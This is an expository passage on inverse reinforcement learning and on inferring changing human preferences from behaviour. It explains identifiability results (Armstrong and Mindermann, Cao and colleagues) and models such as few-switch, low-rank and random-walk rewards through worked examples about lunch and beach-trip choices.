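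A predictor can find a no-regret learner's best option simply by assuming that she likes her last choice most. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total regret over 10,000 choices is at most 100, a predictor who always recommends her previous choice has a total regret of at most 101. A similar bound holds when there are several states, if the predictor recommends the choice she last made in the current state.

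No method can guarantee more than this. Suppose the subscriber watches only thrillers from the first evening. She may love thrillers and hate everything else, or she may like every genre equally. Her behaviour is optimal under both reward functions, so any prediction must be badly wrong about at least one of them, however long the predictor observes her. If the service runs out of thrillers, the predictor has no basis for choosing what to offer her.

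A Boltzmann learner reveals more about her preferences, because how often she picks an inferior option shows how much worse she considers it. If she has watched thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then with β = 1 the thriller score is ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 above the comedy score and ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 above the documentary score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error of this method shrinks to zero if she learns at a reasonable rate and has tried every option. Their bound is looser when she seldom picks some options. They leave open how well a predictor can do on their other measures, which concern matching her choice probabilities and finding her best option.

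This is the same pooling that misled Ana's assistant. It works for a Boltzmann learner because her early mistakes become a shrinking share of the record. If Ana were such a learner and discovered on day 51 that she prefers burgers, pooling would eventually rank burgers first. But 45 of her first 50 lunches were salads, and she still has a salad one day in five, so this would take another 67 days. The proof also assumes that the predictor knows β, which it cannot infer from choices alone.

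Once a person's choices have settled, the record doesn't show whether she discovered her taste or acquired it. The difference may not matter for predicting tomorrow's order, but it matters for judging whether the early salads were mistakes and whether to expect another change. A learner has a reason to stop changing once her estimates are good, while someone whose tastes really change does not. If Ana kept switching for years, the learning explanation would become harder to believe. But the assumptions about both learners concern the long run, so a finite record can't count against them until the modeller specifies how fast Ana learns.

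### Describing outcomes more finely

The remaining version always succeeds, because it builds the change into the description of what the person chose.

Suppose someone drinks tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday and tea on Wednesday. If the only outcomes are "tea" and "coffee", each with a fixed score, at least one of the three choices must be an error or a tie. But if each outcome also includes the day, we can assign a score of 1 each to tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday and tea on Wednesday, and 0 to everything else. These choices score 3 in total and any other sequence scores at most 2, so they maximise a single, unchanging utility function.

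A modeller can do the same with whole histories. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of drinks. If the one that occurred has a utility of 1 and the other seven have 0, her behaviour was again optimal.

The recipe would have worked just as well if she had drunk coffee every day, or tea only on Tuesday. Each of the eight possible sequences maximises some utility function of this kind, so learning that she maximises one rules out none of them. It also doesn't predict her choice on Thursday, because a function that gives 1 to tea that day fits the record exactly as well as one that gives 1 to coffee. Similarly, if each moment has a separate reward function, many different reward functions would fit the same choices.

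One unchanging objective can explain even the choices of the stamp collector in the money pump, who paid thirty cents to get her own stamp back. Her preferences are circular if the outcomes are stamps, but if the outcomes are histories, she may just have liked the history in which she traded stamp A for C, C for B and B for A.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the general form of this explanation. For any policy π, a modeller can define a reward function that assigns 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action, which makes π optimal. If π depends on the past, the modeller can include the whole history in the state.

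*What We Choose, What We Prefer*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, turns this problem into a test for any account of what people choose between: people must be able to violate the axioms of rational choice, because otherwise the theory is useless for many purposes. Utility over complete histories fails this test.

A more specific description of outcomes is still testable if it uses conditions that recur. For example, a modeller might add hunger to the state to explain why someone wants pizza on one evening and not another. Because hunger recurs, what she eats on one hungry evening is evidence about what she will choose on the next, and the model is wrong if she then turns pizza down. A date or a complete history never recurs, so a score attached to one can't be used to predict her later choices.

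### What it costs to keep the objective fixed

Opponents of a fixed objective accept that such models can fit the data, but doubt that the fit justifies the assumptions it requires. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares a model in which only information changes with one in which prior beliefs also change and one in which desires change too. Bradley argues that keeping tastes constant may require a modeller to suppose changes in beliefs that are as ad hoc as the taste changes they replace, and no better constrained by the evidence. In the heroin case, the modeller needs a commodity of euphoria, a stock of euphoric capital and an inelastic demand, when a simpler explanation is that the drug made the user want it more.

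*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) examines a stricter way of describing options more finely. The modeller splits the options into more specific outcomes, gives the person fixed preferences over those outcomes, and attributes every apparent change of preference to new information. For example, "burger" becomes a gamble between a burger that agrees with Ana and one that doesn't.

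Unlike utility over histories, this approach rules out some behaviour, and Dietrich and List argue that it rules out too much. Ana's beliefs must change by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, so she must already have given some probability to every outcome that later matters, including outcomes she had never thought of. Someone who changes only by learning also always stays consistent with earlier plans. Dietrich and List's counterexample is a man fighting an alcohol addiction who refuses to enter a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. He has nothing to learn about wine, and is protecting himself from a change in what he will want. Evans and colleagues' model can represent him, since he is doing what Beth did, but a model in which only information changes cannot.

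To describe every change as learning, the modeller must also assume that the person has beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely distinguished outcomes. Dietrich and List conclude that the theory keeps its simple assumption of fixed preferences only by making the person's mind implausibly complicated.

Biology also gives a reason to doubt that preferences stay fixed, whichever model makes fewer assumptions. If preferences are states of the brain, then things that alter the brain, such as heroin, puberty, pregnancy and some injuries, may alter preferences directly. When a child outgrows toy trains, the cause is probably not a change in the stock of experience built up by playing with them. Stigler and Becker's model might still predict a heroin user's purchases well. But when there is a known mechanism by which something can change what a person wants, a model that holds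 preferences fixed needs a reason to do so, and Stigler and Becker did not give one.

Defenders of fixed objectives can fairly reply that taste change can explain anything too. The claim that Ana's tastes changed on day 51 fits her record as easily as the claim that she always wanted to have burgers from day 51 onward, and is no better at predicting what she will choose on day 101. Dietrich and List face this problem in their theory, in which preferences change when different properties of the options become salient. They concede that the theory might seem able to explain almost anything, but answer that it becomes testable once the modeller restricts it, for example by stating which observable situations make which properties salient.

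A modeller who assumes a change in tastes should say what causes it, how fast it happens and what evidence would show that tastes had not changed. Economists have had little practice at this. *What to Do about Preference Change?* (Hargreaves Heap, 2024) calls preference change a "blind spot" for the discipline. Modellers should also look for a stable explanation first, because those who assume a new taste will not look for one. For example, an unchanged desire for social distinction sometimes explains why a person buys a new coat.

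### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

More data alone cannot settle whether Ana's aims changed or only her choices, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when a person plans perfectly. Rawat and Rust describe this problem as common to economics and inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it becomes much worse when the person may also plan badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. It includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner p applied to a reward function R gives the policy p(R), and an observer who wants to know what someone values has to split that policy into p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so more observation cannot help.

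The observer still cannot find R. For any policy and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects them, if only the planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless. Take Alice's walk to the doughnut shop:

- She wants the café and is bad at resisting temptation.
- She wants nothing at all, and walks that way because that is what she does.
- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and does so perfectly.
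- She wants to avoid exactly those moves, and gets every one of them wrong.

The first explanation is the one most people would consider, and it seems natural to reject the others as contrived. Scientists often reject contrived theories by preferring the simplest one that fits, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this principle by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

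Any planner and reward function that fit the policy can be used to compute it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. The last three explanations are hardly more complicated than the policy, so they are among the simplest available. Once a program contains Alice's moves, it takes only a few more lines to add "and she wants nothing" or "and she wants to make these moves". The realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it.

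A more alarming result is that any realistic explanation has a perverse counterpart that predicts identical behaviour. The counterpart reverses the sign of the reward function and replaces the planner with one that does the opposite of pursuing its reward, so the two reversals cancel out. The program for it is only slightly longer, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer "Alice likes the café" to "Alice hates the café and is perverse". The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic explanation is short. But choosing a language for that purpose would assume the answer.

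Avoiding the result requires an assumption about the planner or the reward that does not come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People evidently share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational and could not have worked that out from behaviour alone.

The Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann formulas contain one such assumption, that people are more likely to choose better options. This rules out the perverse Alice, but it also makes any regular weakness look like a preference. Evans and colleagues assume instead that people depart from good planning only in certain ways, such as hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. Their conclusions about the café are therefore only as reliable as that list. If Alice went into the doughnut shop to see a friend, and their model leaves out friends, they will infer that she gave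 in to temptation or likes doughnuts.

Another approach is to examine how someone reaches a decision as well as what they decide. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with her opponent and call because she wants him to win and his confident manner suggests that his hand is even better. These opposite motives lead to the same action. If she were a computer program, one could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. But the person checking would still have to assume that the part of the program labelled as a card estimate really is one, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

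A constant objective is also an assumption of this kind. It makes Ana's early salads evidence of what she wants today, and no record of her lunches could establish it. A modeller who drops this assumption needs another, about how far and how fast her wants can change, to predict her next choice from her past ones.

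## Giving each moment its own reward function

The most direct way to drop the assumption of a constant objective is to use a time-indexed reward, which is a separate reward function rₜ for each step t. If Ana came to prefer burgers to salads on day 51, r₅₀ scores the salad higher and r₅₁ scores the burger higher. The function can change in any way from one day to the next, so the model can represent sudden, gradual or weekly changes in taste.

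The time-indexed model fits Ana's 100 lunches perfectly. Each day has its own score gap and only one choice to explain, so the best-fitting gap makes that choice certain. The log loss over the whole record is therefore 0, compared with 0.69 for the fixed-agent model. But the time-indexed model has no score for either dish on day 101, so an assistant using it can only give each dish a 50% chance, as it could have done before Ana ate anything.

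One lunch a day is very little data, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour at every step does not uniquely determine their rewards.

### What behaviour leaves open

Their result uses entropy regularisation, which is the technical name for the bonus for randomising in Gleave and Toyer's model. In each state, the bonus is the entropy of the person's policy:

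H = −Σ π(a|s) · ln π(a|s), summed over the actions a

The bonus is 0 if she always does the same thing, 0.33 if she splits her choices 90 to 10 between two actions, and 0.69 if she splits them evenly. With this bonus, the best policy takes better actions more often but never takes one action every time. For a single choice, this policy is exactly the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

Few people value unpredictability for its own sake, and the mathematics doesn't depend on their doing so. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same choice probabilities by assuming that a person always takes the option she likes best, but that her preferences include momentary whims the observer cannot see.

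When choices follow one another, the person weighs both the immediate reward and where the action leads. Three formulas describe this:

Qₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a) + γ·E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Vₜ(s) = ln Σ exp(Qₜ(s, a)), summed over the actions a

πₜ(a|s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

Here s′ is the next state. Vₜ(s) is the value of state s at step t, meaning the highest total of reward and entropy the person can expect from there on. V is 0 after the last step.

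Now take any policy πₜ that gives every action some chance. Choose any numbers νₜ(s), one for each state and step, and set ν to 0 after the last step. Cao and colleagues' result is that the policy is optimal for the reward

rₜ(s, a) = ln πₜ(a|s) − γ·E[νₜ₊₁(s′)] + νₜ(s)

The proof works backwards from the last step. There the middle term of the reward is 0 and no future remains, so Q is ln π + ν. Summing exp(Q) over the actions gives exp(ν), because the probabilities add up to 1, so V equals ν. The probability of each action is exp(Q − V), which is π, the policy we started with. One step earlier, Q also includes the discounted expected value of the next state. Since V equals ν at the next step, this cancels the middle term and again leaves ln π + ν. The same argument applies at each step back to the first.

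Conversely, rearranging the three formulas shows that every reward that fits the policy has this form, with ν as its value function. So there is one fitting reward for each choice of ν, and the policy contains no information about which ν is right. Cao and colleagues explain that an observer of behaviour sees only the combined effect of immediate rewards and preferences over future states.

The result assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state at every step. Estimating these probabilities would require observing the same period many times, but a person lives through it only once.

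### Whatever she did, she wanted

The simplest choice is to set every ν to 0, which makes the reward for an action the logarithm of its probability. If someone keeps 90% of her dental appointments, keeping one scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 and skipping one scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. On this account, she goes to the dentist because she likes going. With other values of ν, she dislikes the drill but wants healthy teeth next year. Both accounts fit her record, but they predict different behaviour if a tablet could protect her teeth just as well.

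A reward of this kind contains no more information than a table of what the person did. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proved that learning rewards of the form ln π is equivalent to fitting the policy π directly by maximum likelihood, which is the standard way to imitate someone. Such rewards resemble the utility functions over whole histories, which also make any behaviour count as getting what one wants.

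Researchers can make this choice of ν without noticing. Cao and colleagues point out that a common form of inverse reinforcement learning treats the value function as constant, and so tacitly assumes that the demonstrator is myopic, meaning that she gives no thought to the future. Such a person would visit the dentist only if she enjoyed it.

### Counting the unknowns

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies time-indexed rewards in a simulated five-by-five grid. At each of 50 steps, an agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. It might explore at first, then get thirsty and head for water, and finally go home. The formula for rₜ gives one equation for each combination of the 25 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, or 6,250 equations in total.

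| | Time-indexed reward | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| Unknown rewards | 6,250 | 125 |
| Unknown values νₜ(s) | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Total unknowns | 7,500 | 1,375 |

With time-indexed rewards, there are 1,250 more unknowns than equations, so the solutions form a space of 1,250 dimensions. Of these, 74 are harmless because they correspond to adding the same constant to every reward at one step or a bonus for the agent's starting square, neither of which ever changes a choice. The other 1,176 can alter the model's predictions when circumstances change. Shehab and colleagues conclude that recovering any reward that fits the behaviour is "not particularly meaningful".

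If the reward is constant over time, the equations far outnumber the unknowns, so most policies fit no constant reward and an observer can find out that the model is wrong. Cao and colleagues proved that when a constant reward does fit, it is unique up to an added constant if the observer knows what the final state is worth and the available actions lead to a sufficiently varied mix of states.

At the last step, the future no longer matters, so choices there depend on immediate rewards alone. If the rewards were the same earlier, any difference in earlier behaviour must come from the future. In economics, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) similarly notes that assuming constant utilities helps to identify a model in which the rest of the problem changes over time, though not one in which everything stays the same. With time-indexed rewards, a modeller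 can't attribute differences between early and late behaviour to the future in this way, because they could come from a change of taste.

### Two explanations of the same day

A two-step example is small enough to solve by hand. Ben starts the day at home. In the morning he can stay there or take a bus to the beach. In the afternoon he can stay or take the bus if he is at home, and swim or read if he is at the beach. An observer sees many such days and finds that Ben splits every choice 50/50. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and nothing after the afternoon counts.

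One explanation is that Ben doesn't care what he does, so everything scores 0. Another is that he dislikes the morning bus, which scores −1, and likes being at the beach in the afternoon, which scores 1 whether he swims or reads.

The second explanation fits just as well. Having two equally good options in the afternoon adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the value of either place. The afternoon is then worth 0.69 at home and 1.69 at the beach. In the morning, staying is worth 0.69 and going is worth −1 + 1.69, which is also 0.69, so he goes half the time.

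Now suppose that, because of a strike, half of the morning buses turn round and bring their passengers home. If Ben is indifferent, he still sets out 50% of the time. If he likes the beach, setting out is worth −1 + (1.69 + 0.69)/2 = 0.19, compared with 0.69 for staying. With a gap of −0.5, he sets out only 38% of the time.

| | Ben is indifferent | Ben likes the beach and dislikes the morning bus |
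|---|---|---|
| Taking the bus in the morning | 0 | −1 |
| Being at the beach in the afternoon | 0 | 1 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that he sets out on a normal morning | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that he sets out during the strike | 50% | 38% |

No number of normal days can show which prediction is right, because his dislike of the bus and his enjoyment of the beach cancel out whenever they are equal. Both could be 1, both could be 5, or both could be −3 if he loves buses and hates sand.

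A constant reward would rule out all of these pairs except 0 and 0. If the bus lowers Ben's reward by 1 in the morning, it also lowers it by 1 in the afternoon, when there is no beach visit left to make up for it. He would then take the afternoon bus 27% of the time, but he actually takes it 50% of the time. The only constant rewards that fit give everything the same score, so they predict 50% during the strike. Time-indexed rewards let the modeller say that the bus had stopped bothering him by the afternoon, which may be true, without requiring any evidence for it.

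### Two different failures

Time-indexed rewards fail to generalise in two ways, which have different causes.

A model that gives each moment its own reward function makes no prediction about later times. Tomorrow's reward function is a new set of unknowns that appears in none of today's equations, so an assistant could know exactly what Ana wanted on each of the first 100 days and still have no idea what she will want on day 101.

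They also make no definite prediction about changed circumstances, even at times the modeller has already observed. In the example of Ben and the strike, his tastes could be the same as on the recorded days, but the record doesn't show how much of each choice was about the bus and how much was about the beach.

The model can still predict what Ben will do if the same day repeats with the same tastes and the same buses. Every reward function that fits his choices gives the same prediction, but a list of how often he made each choice would give it too.

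A constant reward avoids both gaps by assumption, but for someone like Ana the assumption is wrong.

A modeller can't close the second gap by adopting a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use least squares to select a single reward, and say that this picks a representative of the compatible rewards but doesn't show that the others are wrong. A rule that favoured the smallest scores, for instance, would always describe Ben as indifferent, however much he loved the beach.

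Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) also need such a rule in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They want to learn a reward in one setting, such as drivers on a closed test track, for use in another, such as city streets. Their methods first fix the average reward in each state under some reference behaviour. The methods can then efficiently estimate the best policy for the new setting, but only for the reward that the rule selected. Ben's forecast for the strike is 50% if the rule sets the beach's score at 0, and 38% if it sets the score at 1.

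### Observing the same preferences in varied circumstances

The standard remedy for the second failure is to watch the person when actions have different consequences, as they do during Ben's strike. Let x be his liking for the beach. On normal days he sets out half the time, so his dislike of the morning bus must also be x, but observing more normal days would not reveal the value of x. During the strike, setting out is worth x/2 less than staying, so how often he sets out does reveal it. If he sets out 50% of the time, x is 0; at 38% it is 1, and at 27% it is 2.

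Cao and colleagues proved a general version for rewards that stay the same over time. Suppose an observer knows how someone behaves in two environments that differ in where actions lead or in how heavily the person discounts the future. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits the behaviour in both, up to an added constant.

Counting equations and unknowns shows why this works, even when rewards change from step to step, as long as the same sequence of rewards applies in both environments. In the grid, a second environment adds 6,250 equations but only 1,250 unknowns, because it introduces new values ν but no new rewards. The total is then 12,500 equations for 8,750 unknowns. If the environments are different enough, the rewards that still fit differ only in the harmless ways.

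Any difference may be enough if the observer knows the person's behaviour exactly, but real observers have to estimate it, which takes longer when the difference is small. If only one bus in twenty turned back, Ben would set out on 48.8% of mornings if x = 1. An observer would need about 6,400 mornings, or more than 17 years, to distinguish that from 50% by two standard errors. If half the buses turned back, about 67 mornings would be enough.

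When environments are similar, even a reward that reverses the person's preferences can appear correct. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, in which the person wants to be in one of them. Her actions have no influence on where she ends up in the first environment, and very little in the second. The two environments together meet the usual mathematical condition for identifying a reward, yet a reward with the sign reversed, under which she wants to avoid the state she likes, fits her behaviour almost perfectly. A system that used this reversed reward would serve her very badly in a new environment where her actions do determine where she ends up.

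Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, measured the problem in business decisions. They consider a firm whose profit from entering a market depends on whether a rival is there, so the useful variation is in what the rival does. In the simplest case, a tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data, which is roughly the ratio between Ben's two strikes. They applied this to American Airlines and its rival Southwest. Each of the 2,204 cases in their data was one route in one quarter of a year. Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so the data contained little about how American behaved without it. Even for the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence, the uncertainty interval was about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

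An observer who can choose the circumstances does much better. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that picks the environment in which the next demonstration should reveal the most about the reward. They tested it with simulated demonstrators in 100 random mazes, each with three goals of different value. One version learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a method that used the mazes in order did from 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another.

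Villin and colleagues proved that the error in the environments available for demonstrations shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, some error can remain however many demonstrations there are and however well the demonstration environments are chosen, because these other environments may depend on aspects of the reward that none of the available ones reveal.

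### Why preferences have to hold still

All these results assume that the person wants the same things in every environment. Villin and colleagues designed their simulated demonstrators this way. For real firms, Liu and Lin say that payoffs must stay the same, or "each measurement would be a separate game". They add that differences between dates do not automatically help with identification.

Ben's choices show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose he sets out on 50% of mornings in June and on 38% during a strike in July. If his tastes were the same in both months, he likes the beach and dislikes the bus, with x = 1. But the same percentages could also mean that he was indifferent in June and came to dislike the morning bus by 0.5 in July. He would then set out on 38% of mornings in July with or without a strike.

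Counting equations and unknowns gives the same result. If each environment has its own rewards, the second environment in the grid adds 6,250 equations and 7,500 unknowns, for a total of 12,500 equations and 15,000 unknowns. This doubles the number of free dimensions to 2,500, and each further environment adds another 1,250.

Some changing preferences still meet the requirement. If Ben gets thirsty every afternoon, his rewards change during the day but follow the same course each day, so an observer can compare a normal day with a strike day, hour by hour. Changes over a lifetime don't meet it, because an observer can't see the same person go through age 30 once in each environment.

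The practical option is to vary the circumstances quickly, before preferences have changed much. A shop can change its prices within a week, and an assistant can offer different options on successive days. But large changes, such as a new city or a new job, tend to be rare, and they may also change what a person wants. Small changes are easier to make quickly, but each one reveals so little that collecting enough data can take longer than the preferences last.

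Even a successful experiment identifies only the rewards of the period in which it took place. If an observer learned Ben's exact tastes this week, she could predict how he would respond to a strike this week. To predict anything about his response next summer, she would also have to assume something about how much his tastes can change by then.

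## Restricting how preferences may change

Instead of assuming that preferences stay constant, a modeller can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming something about how they change. In the five-by-five grid of the previous section, a separate reward for each of 50 steps meant 6,250 unknown scores. If the reward changes only five times, there are six reward functions with 125 scores each, for a total of 750. If every reward is a mixture of the same two patterns, there are 350 unknowns: 125 scores for each pattern and two weights for each step. Adding the 1,250 unknown values ν brings the totals to 2,000 and 1,600. Both are far below the 6,250 equations, so most behaviour would contradict the assumption, although the count does not prove that only one answer fits.

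Time-indexed rewards give no forecast for later times and no definite forecast for changed circumstances. Some assumptions about how preferences change solve only one of these problems.

### Few switches between constant rewards

Suppose Ana's tastes stay the same for long stretches and change at a few moments. To fit a single switch to her 100 lunches, a modeller can try every possible day, fit one score gap before it and another after it, and keep the day that fits best. The result should be close to the truth: a switch at about day 51, with a gap of 2.20 before it and −1.39 after it. The forecast for day 101 is then a 20% chance of salad, which is correct. The model predicts that her tastes will stay the same until the next switch, but assuming there are few switches doesn't determine when the next one will happen.

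Shehab and colleagues solve a harder version, in which choices follow one another and each depends on what comes later. They start from a known policy and look for the rewards that reproduce it with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards:

1. Start at the last step, where no future remains to be valued.
2. Extend the stretch to earlier steps for as long as one constant reward can reproduce the policy throughout it.
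3. When no constant reward can, place a switch there and record the values ν at the start of the finished stretch.
4. Begin a new stretch at the step before, with those values as the worth of the future, and continue until the first step.

To check a stretch, the algorithm solves a set of linear equations. It doesn't have to check every length, because a reward that fits a long stretch also fits the later part of it. Each check can halve the range of possible switch points, so finding each switch takes about six checks when there are 50 steps.

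This method is greedy, since it makes each stretch as long as possible without considering the rest. It still uses the fewest possible switches, although greedy methods often miss the best solution. Counting from the end, each switch it places is at least as early as the corresponding switch in any other solution, so no other solution can have fewer switches.

The argument also requires that the values recorded for a later stretch never make an earlier one harder to fit. Suppose a constant reward r fits the earlier stretch with some other set of future values, and the recorded values are higher by D(s) in each state. Then r(s, a) + D(s) − γ·E[D(s′)] fits with the recorded values, and it is constant too. (The published proof makes a correction only at the last step of the stretch, which would stop the reward from being constant. Making this one at every step repairs the proof.)

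The smallest number of switches that fits the data may still not be the true number. One constant reward fits Ben's 50/50 choices, so the algorithm would find no switches and model him as indifferent, even if the bus bothered him in the morning but not in the afternoon.

To see how much data the method needs, Shehab and colleagues simulated rewards that changed at five random moments. Each trajectory was one run through the 50 steps, and they averaged the results over ten random reward functions.

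| Trajectories | Switches found (true number: 5) | Agreement with the true stretches (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

With an estimated policy, the algorithm has to accept any reward that fits within a margin of error. Spreading 200,000 runs evenly over the grid would give 8,000 observations of each square at each step, and a margin of about 2.5 percentage points on each action's probability. For an action with a 20% chance, that is about 0.14 on the logarithmic scale of the equations, which is larger than many of the simulated changes. One constant reward can then fit behaviour that several different rewards produced, so the algorithm finds too few switches.

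Nobody will observe a person living through the same period 200,000 times. The method needs that many repetitions partly because it estimates the policy separately at every step before looking for stretches. The search for Ana's switch needed only 100 lunches because it pooled all the days on each side.

A model with few switches handles gradual change badly. If Ana had moved steadily from salad to burgers over the 100 days, the model would represent this as a few sudden jumps between constant preferences, and its forecast would lag behind her during each constant period.

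### A few fixed features with changing weights

The second assumption is that a person always judges options by the same few features, but cares about them to different degrees at different times:

rₜ = U·αₜ

Each column of U gives every option's score on one feature, and αₜ holds the weights at time t. Suppose Ana judges lunch by how healthy and how rich it is. A salad scores 1 and 0, a burger 0 and 1, and a falafel wrap 0.5 and 0.5. With weights of 3 and 1, the salad is worth 3, the burger 1 and the wrap 2. If the weights change to 1 and 3, the salad is worth 1 and the burger 3, but the wrap is still worth 2. The wrap's value is always halfway between the other two, so an assistant that has the feature scores and observes how Ana chooses between salad and burger this week can also predict how she would rate a wrap.

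Shehab and colleagues do not need to know the features in advance. They make the rewards for each step a column of a matrix. If every column is a mixture of the same K patterns, the matrix has rank at most K, so they look for the lowest-rank matrix that reproduces the policy. Because minimising the rank directly is very hard, they instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These measure how much each independent pattern contributes. Computers can solve this problem reliably, but the solution may not have the lowest possible rank.

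The low-rank assumption helps with new circumstances but doesn't predict tomorrow's weights. Shuffling the columns leaves the rank unchanged, so the order of the days doesn't matter. The model also fails if someone starts to care about something new. If Ana begins to worry about animals, features learned from her earlier lunches may not distinguish a beef burger from an equally rich bean burger.

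### Weights that follow a random walk

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, combine fixed features with a rule that links each moment to the next. Each weight follows a Gaussian random walk:

αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ²

The best forecast for tomorrow's weight is therefore today's weight, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of the time ahead. Suppose Ana's score gap is now −1.39 and σ is 0.1 a day. The 95% range for her chance of choosing salad is 17% to 23% tomorrow, but 3% to 64% in 100 days. Neither a constant reward nor a time-indexed one gives a forecast that is precise at first and less precise further ahead.

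The features in this model are "goal maps", each assigning a reward to every place in an environment. To fit the model, the researchers start from random values and alternate between two steps. In the first, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the maps to make the observed behaviour more probable, with a penalty on large rewards. In the second, they hold the maps fixed and adjust the weights, with a penalty on the squared change from each moment to the next. They choose σ and the number of maps by testing on runs they left out of the fitting.

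Because the penalty applies to the square of each change, it is larger for a sudden change than for a gradual one of the same size. Ana's gap fell by 3.59 when her taste changed. The penalty for making that change in one day is 36 times the penalty for spreading it evenly over 36 days, so the fitted weights would start to fall before day 51 and finish falling after it. A larger σ allows faster changes but also lets the weights follow random variation. The random walk also doesn't project trends forward. If someone has been eating less meat every year, it predicts that she will stay at this year's level.

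### A test in changed surroundings

Shehab and colleagues compared three kinds of model on a task where the true rewards were a mixture of two features, a home square and a water square, with weights that followed a random walk. They learned rewards from behaviour in an open grid and used them to predict behaviour in two altered grids. The blocked grid had added walls, and the sticky grid had some squares that held the agent in place 80% of the time, whatever it did. The scores are average log-likelihoods, so closer to zero is better.

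| Basis of the prediction | Blocked grid | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Random-walk reward | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| No reward: old behaviour copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

In the blocked grid, the flexible random-walk model did worse than the fixed one, and both did worse than copying the old behaviour. In the sticky grid, the random-walk model beat the fixed one. The low-rank model came close to the true reward in both grids. So a model that lets rewards change can make worse predictions in new surroundings than one that keeps them fixed, but a model with the right structure can beat both.

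The random-walk model's assumption about the weights was true in this test, so its poor performance probably came from estimation. It ran too slowly to use as much data as the low-rank method, although it had five times as many trajectories as Ashwood and colleagues had used, and it recovered noisier features. On the other hand, the researchers gave the fixed model the true features, which the low-rank method had to learn. They also used tiny grids, gave every method the rules, and reported no error bars on the scores and no results for the few-switches algorithm. The ranking could easily differ on other problems, particularly if the true rewards had no low-rank structure.

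### A few recurring regimes

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that an animal has a few reward functions, or "intentions", and acts on one at a time. The animal switches between intentions according to a Markov chain, so the chance of moving to another intention depends only on the current one. Unlike the few-switches model, this one allows frequent switches but assumes that old intentions will return.

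The fitting method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, starts with a guess at the reward functions and the switching probabilities. It then calculates how probable each intention was at each step, using the steps before and after. It uses those probabilities to re-estimate how often the animal switches intentions and to refit each reward function, giving more weight to steps at which the corresponding intention was probably active. It repeats this until the estimates settle.

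Suppose Ana has a salad regime, in which she picks salad 90% of the time, and a burger regime, in which she picks salad 20% of the time, with a 2% chance of switching each day. If we know she was in the burger regime yesterday, there is a 98% chance she still is today. Seeing her pick a salad lowers that to 92%, a second salad the next day lowers it to 67%, and a third lowers it to 30%, so a switch becomes more likely than not only after the third salad.

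If she is certainly in the burger regime on day 100, the forecast is a 21% chance of salad on day 101 and 45% on day 130. In the long run it approaches 55%, the same as the fixed-agent model's forecast from the pooled record. That is reasonable if her tastes alternate, but if she has given up salad for good, the forecast is less accurate for later days. The model also cannot represent a taste she has never had before.

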